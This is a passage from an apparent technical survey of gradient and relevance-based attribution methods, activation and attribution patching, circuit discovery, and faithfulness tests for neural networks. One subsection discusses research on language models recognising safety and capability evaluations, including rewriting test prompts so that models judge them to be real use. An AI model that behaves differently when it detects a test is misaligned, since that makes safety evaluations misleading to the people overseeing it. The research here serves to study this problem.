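You and colleagues conclude that bypassing the softmax helps most in the middle and later layers. This fits the results on SST, where bypassing it only in layers 7 to 12 works better than bypassing it in all twelve. On IMDB, however, the gain comes from the first seven to nine layers, and bypassing only the last two makes the match worse. A user could choose the layers by such a test, but the choice might not suit another dataset. They tested only BERT-base on text. They suggest that future rules treat a whole attention block as one unit, much as canonization merges batch normalization with a neighbouring layer.

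### Applying the rules to any architecture

New transformer designs appear faster than programmers can write LRP code for them. DynamicLRP, software by Lee and Millan Arias, reduces this work. It assigns rules to basic operations and uses the record of calculations that deep learning libraries already keep for computing gradients. It uses the AttnLRP formulas for attention.

The main obstacle is that this record stores only what gradients need. For an addition c = a + b, both slopes are 1, so the library doesn't store a or b. An LRP rule that divides relevance in proportion to their sizes needs both. DynamicLRP deals with this through what its authors call a promise:

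1. At the addition, it postpones the division of relevance and continues backward through the record.
2. When it reaches an operation with stored values, it repeats the forward calculation from there to recover a and b.
3. It divides the relevance and applies the rules for all the operations it has passed in the meantime.

Transformers often add a layer's input to its output. These shortcuts can leave two postponed calculations waiting for each other, so the software has to pause and queue some operations.

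Its coverage test includes 15 architectures, among them the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model that does not rely on attention. Coverage means only that the software has a rule for an operation, so Lee and Millan Arias also tested faithfulness. The software matched the scores of specialised software on an image transformer and did slightly better on the image classifier VGG (1.77 against 1.69 on a test that removes pixels in order of relevance). They found the method practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model.

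Such scores also have uses beyond explanation. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) add up AttnLRP scores over image or sound tokens to estimate how much a model relies on them, then adjust the model's keys and values to increase their share of the scores.

### IG and the zero embedding

IG on text usually starts from a baseline in which every embedding is a vector of zeros. The zero vector is generally not the embedding of any token, and a standard language model is never trained on text made of such vectors, so its output at the baseline depends on how it extrapolates. The points along the path have the same problem, since scaling a token's embedding to 30 per cent of its size does not produce a weaker version of the word.

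Liu and colleagues found a distortion in IG scores for Llama 3.2, a small open language model, when explaining why it expected the word "liberal" in a sentence that mentioned Columbia. The gradient norms pointed to "Columbia", while IG gave much higher scores to tokens near the start of the sentence. At about 1 per cent of full size along the IG path, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. Halfway along, function words such as "and" often ranked highest. Liu and colleagues attribute the early-token scores to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of their meaning.

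Layer normalization may also contribute to the distortion. Its output doesn't change when its input is scaled, so its gradients are 100 times as large at 1 per cent of the input's full size as at full size, ignoring the constant in the divisor. These large gradients are perpendicular to the embedding, so their products with the embedding cancel when summed over dimensions, but not in the norm that Liu and colleagues used. Summing the scores might therefore reduce the distortion, and a user can check this with the same gradients.

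This detailed evidence comes from one sentence, but Liu and colleagues also tested IG on 1,000 passages with each of six models. The model had to predict the last word of a passage from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the clues are spread over many sentences. They removed the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and summarised the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. A larger fall is better:

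| Model | IG, zero vectors | Gradient × input, zero vectors | IG, padding token | Gradient × input, padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

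The headings show what replaced the removed tokens. A padding token is a filler that software adds to make texts equally long. With either replacement, IG did worse than gradient × input on both Llama models and about equally well on Qwen. On Gemma, IG did worse with zero vectors but not with padding tokens, so that result depends on the test as much as on the ranking.

In a translation task with Gemma 3 4B, IG beat every other method when tokens were replaced with zero vectors, but not when they were replaced with padding tokens. IG therefore does not always over-credit early tokens in language models, though it is a risk to check for. All the IG scores here used only 20 steps, whereas an earlier study found that the completeness gap levelled off at about 500 steps for several language models. More accurate integrals might change the comparison.

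### A baseline the model has learned

Some models have a token that better represents an absent word. BERT learned to fill in words hidden behind a special mask token, so its training included texts with a few tokens missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends this idea to a model that writes text, Steerling-8B. Its training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, with mask tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. The training inputs therefore range from texts with one token missing to texts with every token missing.

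The paper computes leave-one-out scores by replacing each token with the mask. For scores to be faithful, it requires that they predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and that the intervention produce inputs of the kind the model was trained on. Masking a single token meets both conditions, since the score is the measured effect. The individual scores could still fail to predict the effect of masking several tokens because of redundancy.

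A learned mask embedding gives IG a meaningful baseline, but the path from it to the word's embedding runs through mixtures of the two that training does not cover. A user with enough computing time can therefore rank tokens by masking them one at a time and use IG to choose which to test first.

Averaging over possible tokens also avoids an arbitrary replacement, without retraining the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by the log of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the model's response given the full prompt. The denominator is the response's average probability over all tokens that could have stood in that position, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt. In "The capital of France is", the alternatives to "France" would mostly be other places.

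Averaging avoids empty vectors and odd sentences, but it changes what the score measures. If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, the likely alternatives consist mainly of the token itself, and its score is close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily. Averaging over the whole vocabulary also takes far more computation than masking.

### Which words signal a test?

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used IG to study why language models recognise safety and capability tests. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, which would make the results misleading. They applied IG to Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, using 300 prompts written by another language model. Some prompts resembled test questions and others requests from real users.

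Singh and Chaudhary wrapped each prompt in an instruction to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They attributed the difference between the logits of these two answers to the input tokens, using a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. They summed the scores over the embedding dimensions and set the scores of the instruction's tokens to zero. They then combined each token's scores across all prompts, leaving out tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

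The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. In Mini, multiple-choice markers and impersonal test phrasing were prominent among these tokens. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one uses more of the context. The models' written reasoning gives this conclusion some independent support. But a few scores inflated by the part of the path near zero would also make an attribution look concentrated, and this distortion could differ in size between the two models.

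They used the resulting word lists to guide another language model in rewriting test prompts. Rewriting alone changed the verdict from evaluation to deployment for 59.5 per cent of prompts in Phi-3 Mini and 48 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because the rewriting model was also told to remove all testing language and replace generic names, and it might have done nearly as well without the lists.

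Someone who wanted to rely on the order of the tokens would need several checks:

- **Numerical error.** Compute the completeness gap for each prompt, before discarding the scores of the instruction, and double the number of steps until the top tokens stop changing.
- **Baseline.** Keep the instruction intact and replace only the prompt inside it. If the zeros cover the instruction too, part of the path describes a model that no longer has a question to answer. Padding tokens or neutral text of the same length would make useful comparisons.
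- **Position.** Put a neutral sentence before the prompt. If high scores stay with the same place in the text instead of moving with the words, they reflect position.
- **Removal.** Replace high-ranked tokens one at a time and measure the change in the logit difference, then do the same for low-ranked tokens that are equally common. For multiple-choice markers, remove the whole set as well, since one remaining marker may be enough to reveal the format.
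- **New prompts.** Repeat the removals on prompts that played no part in building the ranking. A token needs only three appearances to enter the list, so a high place may reflect a few unusual prompts.

Many prompts in the researchers' data come in pairs that pose the same task as a test question and as a user's request, which allows another comparison. Changing one feature of the request at a time, such as adding answer options or removing the user's explanation, would show directly which features make the model call it an evaluation.

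## Scoring internal components with gradients

Gradient methods can also score a network's internal components, such as a neuron, an MLP block or an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in an attention block). Estimates for components are easier to check than those for input tokens, because a second prompt provides a natural replacement value for every component. A user can make the replacement, rerun the network and compare the measured change in output with the predicted one.

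### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures the change directly. Suppose a language model reads "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. To find out how much one head matters:

1. Run the model on the sentence. Record all activations and an output M, such as the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom".
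2. Run the model on a second sentence that differs in one name, and record its activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the head's activation a with its activation a′ from the second sentence. Later layers respond to the replacement as usual.
4. Subtract the original output from the new one. The head's score is M(a′) − M(a).

Apart from its sign, this is a leave-one-out score. Each component needs its own forward pass, and there can be a very large number of components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the large language model Chinchilla 70B.

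Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The slope comes from the first run. If the activation is a list of numbers, the user multiplies number by number and adds up the products. This is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it has the same trouble with saturation. In the earlier saturation example, now written f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), suppose the activation a is 0 in one run and 2 in the other:

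| Method | Replace 2 with 0 | Replace 0 with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 2 |
| IG | −1 | 1 |

The gradient estimate is zero in one direction and twice the true change in the other, while IG is correct in both. With attribution patching, the choice of which run to alter can therefore move a component from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

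Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects but small estimated ones, because a user who checks only the top of the ranking would miss them. They identified two common causes of these underestimates and named their corrected method AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0, and their attention logits are 10 and 0. The second prompt supplies a key that lowers the first logit to −10, so the head's output falls by almost 1. The slope at 10 predicts a fall of only 0.0009. AtP* recomputes the softmax with the new key or query and uses the gradient only for what follows:

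Σ (A′ⱼᵢ − Aⱼᵢ) · ∂M/∂Aⱼᵢ

A and A′ are the attention weights before and after the replacement. This gives the correct fall in the example. Applying the fix to all keys and queries takes less total compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the negative effect by 11 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass for each of the L layers, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by L − 1. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 10, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 10.1/11, or 0.92. It is close to the true effect only by chance, but the head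 no longer ranks near the bottom.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in order of estimated effect and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every method that avoids gradients, and AtP* improved on it. They did not assess how closely the estimates matched the size of the true effects. They recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention and the plain gradient for neurons, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

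The softmax can hide a component in another way, because attention weights always add up to 1. If two tokens carry the same value, any weight that leaves one goes to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this self-repair. Its method, GIM, changes the backward pass. It halves the attention logits before the softmax to even out the weights, holds the divisor in normalization fixed, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations. But activation patching also shows little effect when another component takes over for the patched one, so compensating for self-repair can move the scores away from the patching results. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that GIM was less accurate than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks, although they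 note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers often build circuits from edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score the edge from component u to component v by

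(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ, with the slopes taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs for the two prompts, zᵥ is v's input, L is the output measure with its sign reversed, and x and x′ are the prompts' embeddings. This method, EAP-IG, scores all edges together with m backward passes, and Hanna and colleagues found that five passes were enough.

EAP-IG moves the whole prompt along the path, so all components change together, whereas activation patching changes only one. For example, suppose the output is M = ab, where both activations are 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Patching a changes the output by −1, and the plain gradient gives exactly this value. Along the EAP-IG path, b changes too, so the estimate for a is −0.6 with five steps and approaches −½ as the number of steps grows. Moving a alone would give −1 but require a separate path for every component.

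The mixed results on GPT-2 small fit this difference. On all six tasks, EAP-IG scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with activation patching scores, higher than the plain gradient's. But the plain gradient better matched activation patching's ranking of all edges. EAP-IG matched the ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit.

Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit by giving every edge outside it the activation from the second prompt and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. For subject-verb agreement, the plain gradient produced useless circuits until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because it missed an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG found. On IOI, both methods levelled off at 60 per cent of the original behaviour, while activation patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

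### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

(a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient is the component's relevance divided by its activation. RelP holds the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed, as CP-LRP does when scoring input tokens. For a smooth activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by a number Φ(z) between 0 and 1, RelP holds Φ(z) fixed. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

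In tests on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and for the running total of all layers' outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. A high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee that the components are ranked in the right order.

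RelP would not help with f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), because its coefficient there equals the gradient. Its advantage must come from how it treats normalization, attention and smooth activation functions.

### Adding a second derivative

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. Its own activation function is a poor guide. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent. They therefore add the network's second derivative along the change δ = a′ − a:

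δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Software can compute Hδ with a second backward pass, without building the whole matrix.

For M = a³, moving a from 1 to 2 raises the output by 7. The first-derivative term contributes 3 and the second-derivative term contributes ½ · 6 · 1² = 3, for an estimate of 6. Splitting the move into two equal steps and including both terms in each gives 6.75. This reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, consistent with the general rule that using K steps divides the error bound by K².

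The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. IG here moves each head's activation separately, in ten steps:

| Model and task | Gradient | Second order | Second order, 5 steps | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
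| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The correction works well for IOI on GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with recalling facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. More steps don't always help either. IG's error on that model was still 18.8 per cent with about 40 backward passes per head. By completeness, IG along a single head's own path should approach the activation patching result, so something other than the number of steps probably causes the remaining error.

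A more basic objection is that correcting a suspect estimate takes more compute than measuring the true effect. The correction takes two backward passes per head, or ten with five steps, while activation patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass per head.

### When the first-order ranking can be trusted

Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a reliability score:

|δᵀHδ| / (2 · |first-order estimate|)

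A score well below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is accurate. When the score is near 1, the error can be as large as the estimate, which may even have the wrong sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components, including 89 per cent of those with errors above 50 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such errors. These figures imply that about 3 per cent of the unflagged components also had them, so a low score is much more informative than a high one.

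Scores with large errors can still rank heads mostly correctly. When Gemma-2-2B recalled facts, the top scores were off by about half the range of true effects, yet Kendall's rank correlation with activation patching was 0.72, meaning that about 86 per cent of all pairs of heads were in the right order. On Pythia-410M the correlation was 0.35, or about 68 per cent of pairs.

The gradient can still misrank individual heads badly. In GPT-2, one head that responds to repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated the problem, and the second-order correction moved the head up to 12th.

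The reliability score can fail for piecewise linear functions. The second derivative of f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the correction does not change the estimates of 0 and 2. When a moves from 0 to 2, the reliability score is 0, its best possible value, even though the estimate is 2 and the true change is 1. Splitting the move into steps helps only because it samples the gradient at more points. With five steps, the method is a left-endpoint sum and estimates the change as 1.2.

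Zhang and Wang assume a smooth output, and the models they tested use smooth activation functions. But a smooth function can still be almost flat where the user measures it. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the reliability score of about 10 is a clear warning, but the second-order estimate is a fall of only 0.01, when the true fall is almost 1. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, recovers the full effect.

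### Using exact measurements

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components with the gradient and then patching the top-ranked ones one by one. The user can also patch random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect missed.

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for components that the user never patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the estimates' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components from all parts of the ranking and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, its average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower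 than that of patching only the components with the largest estimates for about the same computing time. It also had lower errors than the second-order correction and IG at the settings they tested.

The gain had little effect on the top of the ranking, where both ways of using the budget found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to the estimate of every unmeasured effect can't change the signed order of those estimates, though it can change their order by absolute value.

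The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. Reusing errors from earlier prompts is also risky. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall but raised it by 52 per cent on indirect object identification (IOI) in a Qwen2.5 model.

### How consistent and specific the circuits are

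Even accurate scores for single prompts may not give a stable account of a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of components by score. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

With whole heads and MLP blocks as components, the circuits were consistent across examples of the same task. In the median case, the task's circuit contained 88.6 per cent of an example's top components under EAP-IG and 78.4 per cent under RelP. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. The circuits of different tasks shared many MLP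 blocks.

Single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than disabling another task's neurons did, but the circuit contained only about 4 per cent of an example's top neurons. A list of important neurons from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which neurons will rank highly on the next, even for the same task.

In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Arora and colleagues compared several gradient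 methods with their own learned ranking and also traced much of the disagreement to MLP blocks.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the effect's average size. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10 per cent of the average, which is enough to swap the ranks of edges with similar scores.

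Méloux and colleagues then drew new samples of prompts from the same data and rebuilt the circuits with EAP-IG. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.56, which corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 72 per cent for circuits of equal size. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89 per cent overlap, for reporting a circuit as stable.

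## Comparing methods and testing their rankings

People who use attributions often get conflicting rankings. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

To find out how large the disagreements are, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP. They measured top-k overlap and three stricter versions of it, which count a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings, the same sign, or both. They also computed the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order. The results varied with the type of data:

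- **Tables.** One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- **Text.** For a classifier of news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same position. The gradient and gradient × input did better on the looser measure, sharing 61 per cent of their top words.
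- **Images.** LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 per cent of their top regions. IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Top-k overlap was among the higher-scoring agreement measures on COMPAS, but k was 5 and there were only seven features. Two random rankings would overlap by 0.71 on average, so a value near 0.7 shows no agreement beyond chance.

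Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the conflicts that involved it and gradient × input in 7 per cent. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent) and a better match with intuition (32 per cent). Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

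More recent results also show methods agreeing more on which features rank highest than on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME rankings for a credit risk model. The two methods share eight of their top ten features but put only 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight in the same order. The feature LIME ranks first is eleventh under SHAP. SHAP's rankings differed less across five models than the two methods' rankings did, with an average top-10 overlap of 0.86 and about 89 per cent of pairs in the same order.

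### Different fits to the same function

On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with IG, while neither of the first two agreed with either of the others. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation. They show that all six methods, along with leave-one-out and a variant of LIME, fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in the set of altered inputs over which they fit it, called the neighbourhood, and in whether the linear model has to match the network's slopes or its outputs:

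| Method | Neighbourhood | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very small random changes to the features | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | All features shrunk very slightly by the same factor | Slopes |
| IG, baseline of zeros | All features shrunk by the same factor, from 1 down to 0 | Slopes |
| Leave-one-out | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |
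| LIME and KernelSHAP | Groups of features removed, with different weights | Outputs |

The small network from earlier sections shows why two correct fits can conflict. At (3, 1.5), leave-one-out gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.5 and −1.5, and IG gives them 1 and −0.5. Removing x₂ alone raises the output by 1.5, which matches its leave-one-out score, while its IG score implies a rise of only 0.5. Removing both lowers the output by 0.5, the sum of the IG scores. The leave-one-out scores add up to −1, which would wrongly imply a rise of 1.

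Han and colleagues prove that no linear explanation of a non-linear model can fit every neighbourhood. If an explanation fits one neighbourhood closely, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the best linear approximation over all inputs. They construct this second neighbourhood around an input that the explanation fits badly, and users may not care about that neighbourhood. The theorem therefore does not justify a poor fit on the inputs a user asked about.

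They also recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model. For continuous data, these are the gradient, SmoothGrad and the LIME variant. IG and gradient × input instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The recommendation suits questions about small changes, but the investor in the first section needed these products because he wanted to know where the predicted capital came from.

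Two methods can also disagree because one used too few steps or the wrong baseline. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated choices about the reference input, the path, the meaning of an absent feature and the rule for passing scores backward, so it makes sense to compare these settings first. If two calculations share all of them and still give different rankings, at least one contains a numerical error or a bug.

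The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of the methods. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, IG, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A method can therefore score well on a faithfulness test just because the method and the test make the same kind of change to the input.

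### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion scores in earlier sections come from the most common kind of test. Deletion replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the highest ranked, and a smaller area under the output curve is better. Insertion restores the features to an empty input in the same order, and a larger area is better.

The weakness of removing pixels is that the output may fall because a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, not because the missing pixels mattered. To measure how serious this is, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs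 altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. They removed the other 12 first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until they began removing the four informative features.

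The first result is at least partly correct, although they treat it as a failure of the deletion test. All 16 features shared some random noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, and setting x₂ to zero puts the noise back into its output. The model therefore relies on x₂, although x₂ alone carries no information about the label. A deletion test without retraining measures the behaviour of the user's own network, while one with retraining measures what another network could learn from the remaining data.

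### How the removal method changes the verdict

For text, a tester can delete tokens or replace them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tried both on seven language models and four English tasks. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the original prediction remained and repeated the test with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-ranked tokens beat, so 50 per cent is chance.

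In one example, the model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive and the method picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words win against 92 per cent of random sets when the tester deletes the other words, but only 68 per cent when the tester replaces them. Some of the differences were much larger:

| Model and task | Ranking by | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
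| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention weights | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, does one sentence follow from another? | Attention weights | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first task, attention scores slightly ahead of the gradient for Llama 3.2 under deletion but far behind it under replacement. For rankings by attention weights, switching the removal method moved 5 of the 28 model-task combinations across the 55 per cent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They suggest that deletion does worse on long reviews because removing most of a long text badly damages the input. They recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

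Comparing rankings with random sets matters as much as using a second removal method. Under deletion, 18 of 56 rankings had a win rate below 50 per cent, though six of those were above 47 per cent and may be no worse than chance. Fourteen of the 18 came from the gradient, which often gave the highest rank to function words at the start of a sentence. A raw faithfulness score would not reveal these low win rates, because removing almost any part of a text changes the output. In a related test on the steps of models' written reasoning, one Llama model had a raw score of 0.86 out of 1 on short film reviews but a win rate of 20 per cent against random steps.

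Human judgement cannot replace such a test. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a ranking's win rate and its overlap with the words human annotators marked as important.

Some tests try to avoid damaged inputs by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that this creates a different problem, because the tests keep more of the text for methods with larger scores. On film reviews, the test kept about 18 words for IG and 80 for random scores. Random scores then appeared to preserve the prediction better than IG (0.132 against 0.089).

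Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, which leaves their order unchanged. They choose the power so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45 per cent of two words on average, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, keep 60 per cent. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and average the results.

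With this correction, random scores came last at preserving the prediction on both language models. But when the test instead removed the high-scoring words, random scores matched or beat three of the eight other methods on each model. In the curves for short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. IG used only 16 steps, so its results may partly reflect numerical error. The test also depends on the sizes of the scores, so two methods with identical rankings can get different results.

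### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, several times over, and measure their accuracy.
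4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector. A faster fall is better.

On three large image datasets, the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals at each ReLU) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that square or take the variance of many noisy gradient estimates did much better. IG used a black baseline and 25 steps, which is low compared with the step-count measurements for image classifiers. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports poor results for IG on small photographs, where accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

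A ranking can do badly on this test and still be right about the original network. If two features carry the same information and the network uses only one, removing that one does not lower accuracy, because the new network learns to use the other. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a cat, the new network can also learn to recognise the class from the cat-shaped gap. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several successors to ROAR meant to address the problems of a fixed replacement value, including ROAD, which changes how the test removes pixels and fills the gaps.

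Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question whether a better ROAR score shows that a ranking describes the network at all. Suppose the label always equals x₁, but a badly trained network relies on x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₂ first but scores poorly, because a new network can still learn the task after x₂ is removed. A ranking that puts x₁ first regardless of the network gets the best possible score.

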